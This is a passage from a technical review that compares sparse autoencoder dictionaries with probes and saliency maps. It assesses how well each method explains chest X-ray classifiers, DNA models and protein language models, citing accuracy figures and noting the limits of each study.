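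In the position paper's main example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical summaries of texts, selected the features that predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The result favours dictionaries, though Movva is also a lead author of the position paper.

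Peng and colleagues add that an imperfect feature does less harm in discovery than in classification. Once the user has a description such as "expresses surprise", people or a language model can label new headlines for surprise and test whether it predicts clicks, without using the SAE again. The hypothesis could be correct even if the feature had missed half of the surprising headlines, whereas a classifier that relied on the feature would get all of those headlines wrong.

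This argument covers false leads but not missed ones. Researchers will never find a rare disease through a dictionary that has no feature for it, and Korznikov and colleagues showed on artificial data that an SAE can easily miss rare directions. Labelling features can also be hard in science. A language model can recognise surprise in a headline, but establishing whether a residue stabilises a protein may take a specialist or a laboratory experiment.

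Probes can also reveal patterns that researchers did not expect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both methods on telling AI-written text from human text. One SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers then ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that its highest scores were also on punctuation. Both methods also helped them find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. However, an SAE feature performed better than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, and a probe gives only one direction, which may combine several causes that a dictionary would list separately.

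Smith and colleagues similarly found that a feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless ones included questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, but accept that Kantamneni and colleagues' method might have revealed it.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a modest sense, to mean that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but they count it as a discovery that surprise predicts clicks. In the same sense, a hospital "discovers" that its classifier relies on drains. This is valuable in an audit, but it is very different from finding a concept that is new to biology. There is more evidence that dictionaries can generate hypotheses than that they do so better than other methods, since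 few studies have compared them with other ways of exploring the same data. Marks notes that semantic search was a good alternative in an exercise where teams had to find a language model's hidden flaw.

### Choosing a method, and combining them

If the user can name the concept and label examples of it, a probe is the better first choice, even with few labels. The probe should have matched negatives, a pooling method that suits the data and a test set from another source. If the user cannot name the concept, a dictionary can suggest candidates. To find out whether the model uses the concept, the user needs an intervention, or at least a sensitivity test such as TCAV, because neither a probe's accuracy nor a feature's name shows this.

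The two methods work well in sequence. Suppose a dictionary for chest X-rays has a feature that seems to mark a type of cable that nobody had considered. A radiologist labels the cable in a few hundred new images, and the hospital trains a probe on those labels. The probe can then find the cable more reliably than the feature did, and the hospital can compare the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the cable. A team studying Pleiades, a DNA model, also used probes and an SAE together in work on a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to remove formatting differences from their data before they trained the final probes. This probably made the probes look better, because they could no longer learn those differences.

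In another combination, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight features in an SAE probe by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, which was small compared with the drop caused by the shift.

Marks thinks dictionaries are more promising when no dataset separates the wanted concept from the unwanted one. If almost every pneumothorax X-ray in a collection shows a drain, a probe trained on it cannot learn whether to detect the drain or the collapsed lung. A dictionary trained on a wider collection might have separate features for the two, and the hospital could exclude the drain feature from its classifier without collecting new labels. Marks and colleagues did something similar to make a classifier that predicted professions from biographies rely less on gender. He acknowledges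 that deleting gendered words also worked well, which makes the result less impressive. Deleting a drain from an X-ray is harder, but the approach would work only if the dictionary had learned to represent the drain and the disease separately.

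## Sparse dictionaries compared with saliency maps

A saliency map traces one output back to parts of one input, so a hospital can use it to investigate why its classifier flagged a particular X-ray. A dictionary describes what the model's activations contain across many X-rays but does not link this to any output. Combining the two gives an estimate of how much each dictionary feature contributed to a prediction.

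### How the methods assign scores

A **gradient map** scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output, so it can miss an important feature when the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's pneumothorax score rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a line in the X-ray rises from 0 to 1, and the score then stays at 1. If the line's brightness is 2, the gradient is zero and the map is blank there, even though erasing the line would lower the score to 0.

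**Integrated gradients** avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and moving to the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. For the line, the gradient is 1 in the first half of the steps and 0 in the second, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the output on the image and the output on the baseline. The scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline, and an all-black image is an unnatural baseline for X-rays.

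**Grad-CAM** uses the activations of a late layer in a convolutional network, where each channel forms a small, coarse image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes how the method averages the output's gradient over each channel to get that channel's importance, sums the channels at each position weighted by importance, and sets negative sums to zero. If two channels have importances of 0.5 and −0.2, a position with activations (4, 1) scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with activations (1, 5) gets −0.5, which becomes 0.

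**In-silico mutagenesis** is common for DNA. The user replaces each base in turn with each of the three alternatives and reruns the model each time, which takes 3,000 runs for 1,000 bases. Each score is the change in the model's output for a real sequence. A gradient instead describes the effect of a tiny step from one base towards another, such as from A towards G, although no DNA sequence lies between the two. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, name this as one source of noise in gradient maps of DNA. But changing one base at a time can miss a binding site that matters, because if a sequence has two copies of the site and either is enough, mutating one does not change the output.

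### Does the map depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when the model changes. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

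Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps for a random network as for a trained one. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Once the top layers were random, the signed scores from integrated gradients no longer correlated with the original ones, but the outline of a bird could still be seen in the map. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone looking only at the picture could easily mistake it for an explanation.

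*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weight test depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the test on one dataset therefore suggests a problem with the method but doesn't prove one. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the model learned. Comparing a sparse dictionary with one from an untrained model can likewise show only that the dictionary depends on what the model learned.

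### Chest X-rays

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to classify NIH chest X-rays. They tested both classifiers on X-rays from other NIH patients, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The Grad-CAM maps for both classifiers passed the random-weight test.

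The maps were still poor at locating disease. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network's maps correctly located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of NIH cases but thickening of the lung lining in only 5.3% of Hanoi cases.

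An older study, *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021), was more favourable to saliency maps. It tracked the eyes of five radiologists and found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM matched their gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other.

Both studies compare the map with a radiologist's annotations rather than with what the model used. If a classifier relies on chest drains, a correct map should be brightest on the drain, but a localisation test may count that as a miss. A low hit rate can therefore mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

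Doctors might still use the maps as a warning if implausible maps accompanied wrong predictions. Chapagai and colleagues also tested this, by measuring how concentrated each map was on the chest and using that measure to separate correct positive calls from wrong ones. Between 47% and 66% of their classifiers' positive calls were wrong, so the test included many errors. The table gives the AUROCs for the convolutional network.

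| Hospital | Map's concentration on the chest | Distance of the model's score from its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector tuned at NIH did not meaningfully improve the detector at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for the convolutional network. Predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often at NIH but right more often in Hanoi. The measure is also crude, because a drain lies mostly inside the chest and a map that highlights one would look plausible.

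Some newer work changes the classifier so that the map is exact. Many convolutional networks end by averaging each channel over the image and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Weighting first and averaging afterwards gives the same score, so each square's weighted sum is its exact share of the score. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) builds networks that compute these sums directly, and can penalise large values to keep the maps sparse. For pneumonia on X-rays, one network's AUROC was 0.988 before the change, 0.983 after it, and 0.979 with the penalty. The exact map removes most of the doubt about which squares counted, but each square of a late layer also contains information from its surroundings, and the map does not show what the network detected there.

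### An audit of explanations in genomics

In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) first examined how researchers use explanation methods. They searched abstracts from 2010 to 2025 and had a language model extract the details of 3,575 papers. One team member checked 100 of these papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's entries.

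One literature review reports that 86% of the studies used a single explanation method. Nearly half judged the explanations by eye, and only 2.81%, about 100 papers, tested them in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successful examples and did not mention failures. The search terms also covered proteins and gene expression, so these figures are not limited to DNA models.

The team then audited five methods on three DNA models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). The models had to predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that controls gene activity by binding to DNA, binds a given sequence. UniBind, a database of binding sites supported by experiments, supplied the correct locations. Besides integrated gradients and in-silico mutagenesis, the audit covered:

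- DeepLIFT, which divides among the bases the difference between the output and the output on a reference sequence
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the sequence
- the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how much changing one position alters the model's predictions at the others

**Agreement between methods.** Averaged over models and transcription factors, the rank correlation between two methods' scores ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for in-silico mutagenesis and LIME. These correlations cover every position, including the many that probably do not matter, so some disagreement is harmless. The overlap between two methods' 20 highest-scoring positions is a better measure of agreement. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients overlapped most, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.494, meaning that the positions on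 both lists made up 49.4% of the positions on either. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 positions, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the top positions.

To test how faithful each method was to the model, Zhou and colleagues masked bases in order of importance and measured how fast the predicted probability fell. On NTv3, integrated gradients did best for most transcription factors. For SP1 and TBP, the probability stayed high whichever method chose the bases. They conclude that no method reliably found what drove these predictions. The models may instead have relied on the overall mix of bases, so that no small set of positions was decisive.

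**Agreement with biology.** For each method, the team considered stretches the same length as the true binding site, took the one with the highest total score, and measured how much of it overlapped the site.

| Transcription factor | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Typical overlap on NTv3 |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, strong binding pattern | Above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long, strong binding pattern | 0.2–0.4 |
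| GATA1 | Short pattern, about six bases | 0.2–0.4, but near zero for the Categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | Near zero |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | Near zero |

NTv3 still classified 87% of the SP1 sequences and 85% of the TBP sequences correctly, but it may not have used the binding sites to do so. Zhou and colleagues matched positive and negative sequences by chromosome and length, but a model could still recognise SP1 regions by their share of G and C. They suspect that base composition explains the failures. If so, a saliency map that misses the binding site could accurately show what the model used but still not help a biologist find the site.

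Zhou and colleagues did not test SAEs in their audit and mention them only as another family of methods, so the audit is not evidence that a dictionary would have done better. The minimum standards they propose, which would suit dictionary papers equally well, are to use at least three methods of different types, compare them with random scores and shuffled sequences, and report results for all test cases instead of a few chosen ones. For laboratory tests, they recommend choosing targets in advance from the whole range of scores.

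Results were better in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026), which traced cell-type predictions back to individual genes. The highest-scoring genes matched known marker genes far better than the most active genes did. For 22 types of blood cell, the match was also closer when the prediction was correct.

### What a dictionary adds, and what it lacks

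A saliency map shows one bright area where a good dictionary would have separate features for the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung, and both could be active on the same patch. The same feature can also be tracked across images, so the hospital can count how many of its 50,000 X-rays activate the drain feature, compare the counts between departments, and look at the images where the feature is active but the diagnosis is negative. To do this with saliency maps, someone would have to look at thousands of images and decide what each bright spot was.

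Saliency maps can reveal general patterns too, at least for DNA. Nagai and colleagues describe TF-MoDISco, a program that collects the high-scoring stretches from many sequences and groups similar ones into recurring motifs. Grouping is easier with DNA than with X-rays, because two copies of a motif contain nearly the same letters, while two drains may share hardly any pixels. Nagai and colleagues warn that SAE features often split a biological concept or merge several, so a dictionary's categories may be no cleaner than TF-MoDISco's.

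A dictionary does not show whether a feature affects the output, since later layers may ignore an active feature. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues criticize earlier work on single-cell models, including work with SAEs, for this reason.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution supplies this link by applying the gradient method to features instead of pixels. Let *g* be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. A small step *v* in the activation changes the output by about *v·g*. Removing feature *i*, with weight *fᵢ* and direction *dᵢ*, is the step −*fᵢdᵢ*, so the feature's contribution to the output is approximately

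*fᵢ (dᵢ·g)*

Suppose the drain feature has weight 2 on an X-ray, and the dot product of its direction with the gradient is 0.3. Its contribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so removing it should lower the pneumothorax score by about 0.6. If the score was 1.5 before conversion to a probability, the probability would fall from 0.82 to 0.71. A feature for ribs with weight 5 and dot product 0.01 contributes only 0.05, so it affects the score much less than the drain feature even though it is more active.

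If a feature is active on several patches, the user adds up its contributions. One forward and one backward pass give the contributions of all features, whereas ablation needs a new forward pass for each feature. The method also estimates the contribution of *e*, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, as *e·g*. If this is large compared with the features' contributions, the classifier may be using something for which the dictionary has no feature.

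The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate until the feature's weight reaches zero. This assumption often fails in one of three ways:

- **The slope changes.** Suppose the score rises by 0.3 per unit of weight only above a weight of 1.5, and is flat below. At weight 2 the formula still gives 0.6, but removing the feature lowers the score by only 0.15.
- **Two features back each other up.** Suppose the drain and the lung edge would each raise the score from 0 to 1, and the score cannot exceed 1. With both present the gradient is zero, so the formula gives both a contribution of 0. Ablating either one alone also changes nothing.
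- **The output is a probability close to 0 or 1.** At a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the probability is about a hundredth of the gradient of the underlying score. It is better to use the score.

Integrated gradients helps with the first two. In the second example, raising both weights together from zero to their actual values gives each feature a contribution of 0.5. The baseline is also less arbitrary than a black image, because a weight of zero means that the feature is absent. Ablating the features with the largest estimated contributions, along with some active features whose estimates are near zero, takes less compute and tests whether the output changes as predicted.

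The user can then calculate how each pixel affects the drain feature's weight, which gives a saliency map for that feature. The map has the usual weaknesses of gradient maps, but it shows where the model detected the drain. Researchers working with Pleiades, the DNA model, also used feature attribution to find the nine features behind their candidate blood test.

### Few direct comparisons

Few studies have compared the two approaches on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports SAE features for transcription factor binding sites in a small HyenaDNA model, with fairly high precision but variable recall. Zhou and colleagues also used a HyenaDNA model, but the two results aren't comparable because matching features to known binding patterns is a different test from finding the site behind one prediction.

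Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model, to recognise Alzheimer's disease from written summaries of patients' tests and records, and it reached 72% accuracy. They then applied six attribution methods to its last layer, with and without an SAE. They also trained another network, TEO, to merge the six results into one explanation.

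The explanations were scored on how concentrated they were and how little they changed when the input changed slightly. The table gives the average scores for patients with Alzheimer's disease.

| Method | Instability (lower is better) | Concentration (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 5.61 | 0.33 |
| Gradient × activation with SAE | 5.63 | 0.20 |
| TEO | 5.05 | 0.42 |
| TEO with SAE | 1.62 | 0.27 |

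The SAE made TEO much more stable but barely changed the stability of gradient × activation, which multiplies each activation by its gradient. Mamalakis and colleagues write that the gradient methods hardly changed, yet report highly significant improvements for some of them. Both can be true if the improvements were consistent but tiny. TEO's large gain is hard to interpret because its training objective included the measures the team used to score it.

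Neither measure shows whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation that highlighted the same words for every patient would be perfectly stable. The team also asked ChatGPT to judge the highlighted text, and it found more clinically meaningful content with the SAE, but this only tests whether the explanations are plausible. Because the explanations were scores for words, the study did not test whether doctors learn more from named features than from a saliency map.

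Zhou and colleagues' audit would be a good basis for a fairer comparison. A team could train a dictionary on one of the same models, rank its features by their contribution to each prediction, and check whether the top features activate on the true binding site. It could then ablate the features in that order, mask bases in the order given by each saliency method, and compare how much of the prediction each approach explains relative to random choices. SP1 would be the most interesting case, because a feature for GC-rich DNA could reveal a shortcut that a map of individual bases cannot identify.

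## Uses on protein models

Developers train a protein language model on millions of natural protein sequences by hiding some of the residues (about 15% for ESM-2) and having the model predict them from the rest. The training data have no labels for what a protein does or how it folds, but the model's activations contain information about both.

Some researchers looked for this information in the model's attention weights, which set how much the activation at one residue contributes to the activation at another. The review *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) reports that up to 63% of high-confidence weights connect residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. A dictionary feature might also show what the model has detected at those residues, which an attention weight does not.

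### The first dictionaries for ESM-2

Three groups published SAE studies of ESM-2 in 2025. Simon and Zou, whose 2024 preprint later appeared in *Nature Methods*, used SAE features to fill in missing database entries and to steer the model's sequence generation. One of those entries, a Nudix label, was a rediscovery because InterPro already listed it. They also report features that may mark new protein motifs.

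In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The later nanobody study follows their method of fitting a linear regression from feature weights to a property of interest, and a later study of glaucoma mutations reuses their dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS*) also reports features with a recognisable biological meaning.

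The share of features with a known meaning depends heavily on the rule for counting them. Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5 and counted fewer than 20% of features. Setlur and colleagues accepted any statistically significant link and counted 94% at one layer.

Setlur and colleagues also tested whether ESM-2 uses its features that represent the shape of a protein's backbone. When they removed such features, ESM-2's predictions of which residues touch each other shifted toward the shape those features represented. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* extended dictionaries to ESM2-3B, the language model inside the structure predictor ESMFold, because earlier work had not established what causes such a model's structure predictions.

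### Enzyme function from the ESMC dictionary

The largest public resource so far is the dictionary for ESMC 6B. According to Hu and colleagues, its developers released it in January 2026. The GPT-5 descriptions group its 16,384 features into categories, including binding sites (2,984 features) and catalytic function (1,189 features). The developers also published the feature weights for 6.8 billion proteins, so a laboratory can search for a feature without running the model.

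Hu and colleagues used these weights to predict the first three parts of an enzyme's Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code for the reaction it catalyses. They used 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes from 161 subclasses, 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each enzyme, they averaged the feature weights over all residues and kept the 64 strongest features. They then fitted a logistic regression, using the presence or absence of each feature as input.

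The regression's top prediction was correct for 78.9% of the test enzymes, or 85.6% when its input also included the feature weights. A regression on three-residue fragments of the sequence scored 57.3%. BLASTp, a standard program that finds the most similar known protein, scored 80.5% when each enzyme was given the label of its match.

BLASTp found no match for 123 of the 974 test enzymes, and its 80.5% accuracy counts these as errors. It was right on about 92% of the other 851. The features are therefore most useful for the 123 without a match. For 62.1% of these, the correct subclass was among the regression's top five predictions. A sensible procedure would run BLASTp first and use the features when it finds no match.

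Hu and colleagues did not report a regression on ESMC's original activations, so it is unclear what the dictionary added. In the language model tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, ordinary probes usually did as well as SAE probes. The dictionary does supply readable descriptions, but they have not been tested.

A harder test removed a whole subclass from training and scored only the first part of the EC number, which has seven possible values. Predictions from the features were right 47.7% of the time, and predictions from the sequence fragments 26.6%. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, but always answering "hydrolase", the most common class, would be right for about 23% of the full benchmark. All the enzymes in both tests had known functions, so the correct predictions are rediscoveries.

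The paper also lists 169,859 groups of poorly characterised proteins that may be enzymes. The researchers found them without using the dictionary, by searching the names of known protein domains for enzyme-related keywords. Nobody has yet tested these proteins in a laboratory.

### Features of Boltz-2

Structure predictors hold different information from language models because they are trained on solved structures, and some also take small molecules as input. Migliorini and colleagues trained their PairSAE dictionaries on Boltz-2's activations for proteins with bound molecules. For each UniProt concept, they chose the best feature on validation data and scored it on test data. At the better of two layers, 29.1% of the concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5. The share rose to 53.2% when they used a more lenient recall, counted over whole complexes instead of residues. One of the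 clearest features, with an F1 of 0.93, marks the active sites of proteases, which are enzymes that cut proteins.

Single neurons from the last layer of ESM-2 650M, used as the baseline, reached the same score for 0.8% and 19.7% of the concepts. The gap between features and neurons is large, but part of it may come from the difference between Boltz-2 and ESM-2. Neurons from Boltz-2 would be a fairer baseline.

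Migliorini and colleagues then looked for features related to binding affinity, the strength with which a molecule binds. They took each feature's maximum weight in each of 980 complexes and used these values to predict affinity with a LASSO regression, which sets most coefficients to zero. The regression used 291 of the 16,384 features and explained about 53% of the variance in affinity. These affinities were Boltz-2's own predictions, not laboratory measurements, so the result concerns the model.

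At each layer, most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecule, where few annotations exist, and the team could not name them. A chemist would have to work out what such a feature detects before anyone could use it to form a testable hypothesis about binding.

### What learning to fold added in RumiFold

*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) trained a general chat model, Qwen3-8B, to predict protein structures. A frozen protein language model, ESM-C, supplies an activation for each residue. The chat model processes these activations in two passes, predicts the backbone, and stores values for every residue. It uses the stored values when a user asks what the protein does. Lu and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on these values, with 64 features active at a time.

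Replacing the values with their reconstructions lowered the F1 of the predicted functions only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.774, so the dictionary retains most of what the model needs for this task.

Next, the team compared the features with more than 9,000 SwissProt concepts. The team labeled a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. The table compares the ESM-C input with the stored values before and after training on Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for protein function. The last two columns show the number of concepts with a dedicated feature.

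| Dictionary trained on | Features with a label | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before function training | 13.6% | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after function training | 13.7% | 35 | 19 |

The untrained dictionary had labels for 1.1% of its features, so the 13.7% is unlikely to be due to luck. However, the labelling rule used the untrained dictionary as its threshold, so that dictionary's low score was partly a result of the rule itself. The comparison also shows only that training the dictionary mattered. The ESM-C row is more informative about RumiFold.

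Most labelled features detect a protein family or domain, and the ESM-C dictionary has more of these. The RumiFold dictionary has more features for binding sites and active sites, and much of the increase came before RumiFold was trained on any function labels. A biologist looking for functional residues would do better with the RumiFold dictionary, even though it would rank last by labelled features. The rise from 13 to 19 active sites is small enough that it could depend on the random seed.

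About one labelled feature in a hundred picks out a particular kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) or the cysteines in disulfide bonds (F1 0.75). All of these labels describe known biology. Lu and colleagues did not ablate or amplify any feature.

The paper's one new hypothesis about a protein came from a different method. RumiFold predicted that DORIP1, a protein that binds a dopamine receptor, might cut other proteins. Lu and colleagues removed individual residues from the model's input and found that the prediction depended most on a cysteine at position 57. The model's separate function classifier gave this activity a low score, and nobody has tested the prediction in a laboratory.

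### Explaining predictions about myocilin

Mutations in the gene for the protein myocilin can cause glaucoma, a form of irreversible blindness. *GOLF* (Walton, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called EVE on 4,119 relatives of the domain where most of the harmful mutations lie. EVE classified 31 of 32 known variants correctly. Only seven were benign, so always answering "harmful" would have been right for 25.

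To explain EVE's predictions, Walton and colleagues passed mutated sequences through ESM-2, applied the dictionary from Adams and colleagues, and fitted a regression that predicts EVE's scores from the average feature weights. Because the dictionary describes ESM-2's activations rather than EVE's, the regression can show which patterns in ESM-2 accompany a high EVE score, but EVE may have computed that score in another way.

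The features most associated with benign predictions were active on valine and isoleucine, and those most associated with harmful predictions were active on threonine and phenylalanine. Walton and colleagues connect this with the tightly packed, water-repelling residues that stabilise the domain, but the match is loose because phenylalanine also repels water. At best the features recovered known chemistry, and the researchers write that laboratory experiments would have to confirm that these residues matter.

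### Designing disordered regions

About 30% of the residues in human proteins lie in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Design methods that start from a structure do not suit these regions. *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 54 million predicted disordered regions and then used a dictionary to guide what the model generates.

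They started with sequences known to share a location or function, such as 101 from the nuclear pore, the channel into the cell nucleus. For each feature, they compared how often it fires in these sequences and in others. If a feature fires in half of the nuclear pore sequences and a tenth of the rest, the odds are 1 and 1/9, and the log odds ratio is log₂ 9, or about 3.2. They used the 30 features with the highest ratios as the target.

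The model then generated sequences and received a reward for each:

*R = (share of target features that fire) − ((L − L₀)/L₀)² − ((H − H₀)/H₀)²*

Here *L* is the sequence's length, *H* measures how varied its amino acids are, and *L₀* and *H₀* are the desired values. If the desired length is 100, a sequence of 110 residues that has the desired variety and activates 24 of the 30 features scores 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79. The penalties make the model less likely to activate features by generating very long or repetitive sequences.

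Across eight design tasks, the generated sequences activated 90% of the target features on average, compared with 24% for sequences produced by steering, which amplifies the same features in the model. For the nuclear pore, a program that predicts where proteins gather in the cell gave the generated sequences an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.33 for the steered sequences and 0.42 for natural nuclear pore sequences.

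The designs outscored natural proteins, which is a reason for caution. Natural sequences with the desired functions activated only 21% of the target features, so the designs contain far more of these patterns than natural proteins do, and that excess alone may raise their scores. The scoring program and the sequences used to choose the features also come from the same earlier study. For four of the six locations, including the nuclear pore, Liu and colleagues showed by shuffling the residues that most of the score depended on their order, not only on the mix of amino acids.

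Several of the target features are rediscoveries of known patterns, such as the repeats of phenylalanine and glycine in nuclear pore proteins. The designs are predictions that the reported computer experiments cannot confirm. The same is true of the enzymes designed in *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, where fixing some features at chosen values and removing others during generation raised predicted activity.

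### Candidate residues for stable nanobodies

Murakami and colleagues came closest to using their features to find something new about proteins. Adapting ESM2-8M to predict melting temperatures raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured temperatures from 0.695 to 0.780 on 147 test nanobodies. A regression on the SAE features did about as well, at 0.787. The features with the largest coefficients in this regression should be most relevant to stability.

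The feature with the largest positive coefficient was active on a glutamate at position 51, one of four positions known to distinguish nanobodies from ordinary antibodies. Another marked a cysteine in the disulfide bond that holds the nanobody together. Both features matched what was already known about nanobodies. Two more features marked a tyrosine at position 104 and a methionine at position 41. Murakami and colleagues propose that these residues could stabilise the protein by filling space in its core. Several of the other top features were hard to interpret.

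To test these two ideas, the team simulated how mutations change the folding energy. For each residue, they tried the proposed position and two neighbouring ones. A negative change means the mutation makes the nanobody more stable.

| Mutation | Simulated energy change (kcal/mol) | Melting temperature change predicted from features (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Alanine to tyrosine, position 102 | +2.11 | −0.75 |
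| Valine to tyrosine, position 103 | +0.13 | −0.22 |
| Phenylalanine to tyrosine, position 104 | −1.65 | +0.58 |
| Histidine to methionine, position 40 | −7.69 | +0.80 |
| Histidine to methionine, position 41 | −8.89 | +1.11 |
| Glycine to methionine, position 42 | −2.66 | +2.07 |

The simulation favoured the proposed position in both groups. It agreed with the features on the direction of the change for eight of nine mutations, these six and three others. The sizes of the changes are less convincing, because proteins of this kind are typically only about 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable folded than unfolded, and a gain of 8.89 kcal/mol from one residue is hard to believe. The simulation is also a model rather than an experiment, and Murakami and colleagues did not make any of the mutants. The two residues therefore remain candidate findings.

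| Result | How researchers tested it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Features for known sites, motifs and families | Comparison with databases | Rediscovery |
| Enzyme classes predicted from features (Hu and colleagues) | Held-out enzymes of known function | Rediscovery |
| Residue types linked to myocilin predictions (Walton and colleagues) | Comparison with known chemistry | Rediscovery |
| Patterns typical of disordered regions (Liu and colleagues) | Comparison with known patterns; prediction programs for the designs | Rediscovery; designs untested in the laboratory |
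| Possible new motifs (Simon and Zou) | No independent confirmation | Candidate finding |
| Stabilising residues in nanobodies (Murakami and colleagues) | Simulation | Candidate finding |

A laboratory could move the nanobody candidates to the fourth level by making the mutants and measuring their melting temperatures. The three methionine mutants would be the most informative, because position 42 ranks first by the features and last by the simulation. The gains predicted from the features are 0.8 to 2.1 °C, well below the adapted model's average error of 5 °C, so the laboratory would need repeated measurements to tell the three apart. If the simulated energies are even roughly right, the gain at position 41 should be far larger and easy to see.

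## Uses on genome models

Much of the work of understanding a genome is annotation, which means marking where genes begin and end, which stretches of DNA control them, and which came from viruses. Developers train DNA models on unannotated sequences, so a feature that fires on genes or viral DNA could help biologists annotate a newly sequenced organism. Most of the evidence so far comes from Evo 2.

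### The Evo 2 dictionary

Garyk Brixi, Matthew Durrant and colleagues described their dictionary in the 2025 preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. Working with Goodfire, they trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of an intermediate version of the smaller, seven-billion-parameter Evo 2 model. The SAE keeps 64 of its 32,768 features active per base on average.

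The team trained the dictionary on activations from one billion bases, half from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and half from eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus. According to the preprint's methods, the prokaryotic half came from 2,752 complete genomes and the eukaryotic half came only from gene-rich regions in 16 species, although the main text describes both as complete genomes. Without the other eukaryotic regions, the dictionary may lack features for DNA far from any gene, where some of the sequences that control human genes lie.

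Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers of Evo 2 and chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection (*Interpreting Evo 2*, 2025). *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* offers some independent support for this choice. In that benchmark, plain activations from layer 26 gave the best results across tasks, and those from deeper layers did much worse. This shows that layer 26 holds useful information, but not that its SAE features are cleaner than those of other layers.

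### Contrastive feature search

Brixi and colleagues used contrastive feature search to find a feature for a given annotation. They took stretches of DNA where the annotation applies and stretches where it does not, averaged every feature's weight over each group, and looked for the features whose averages differed most.

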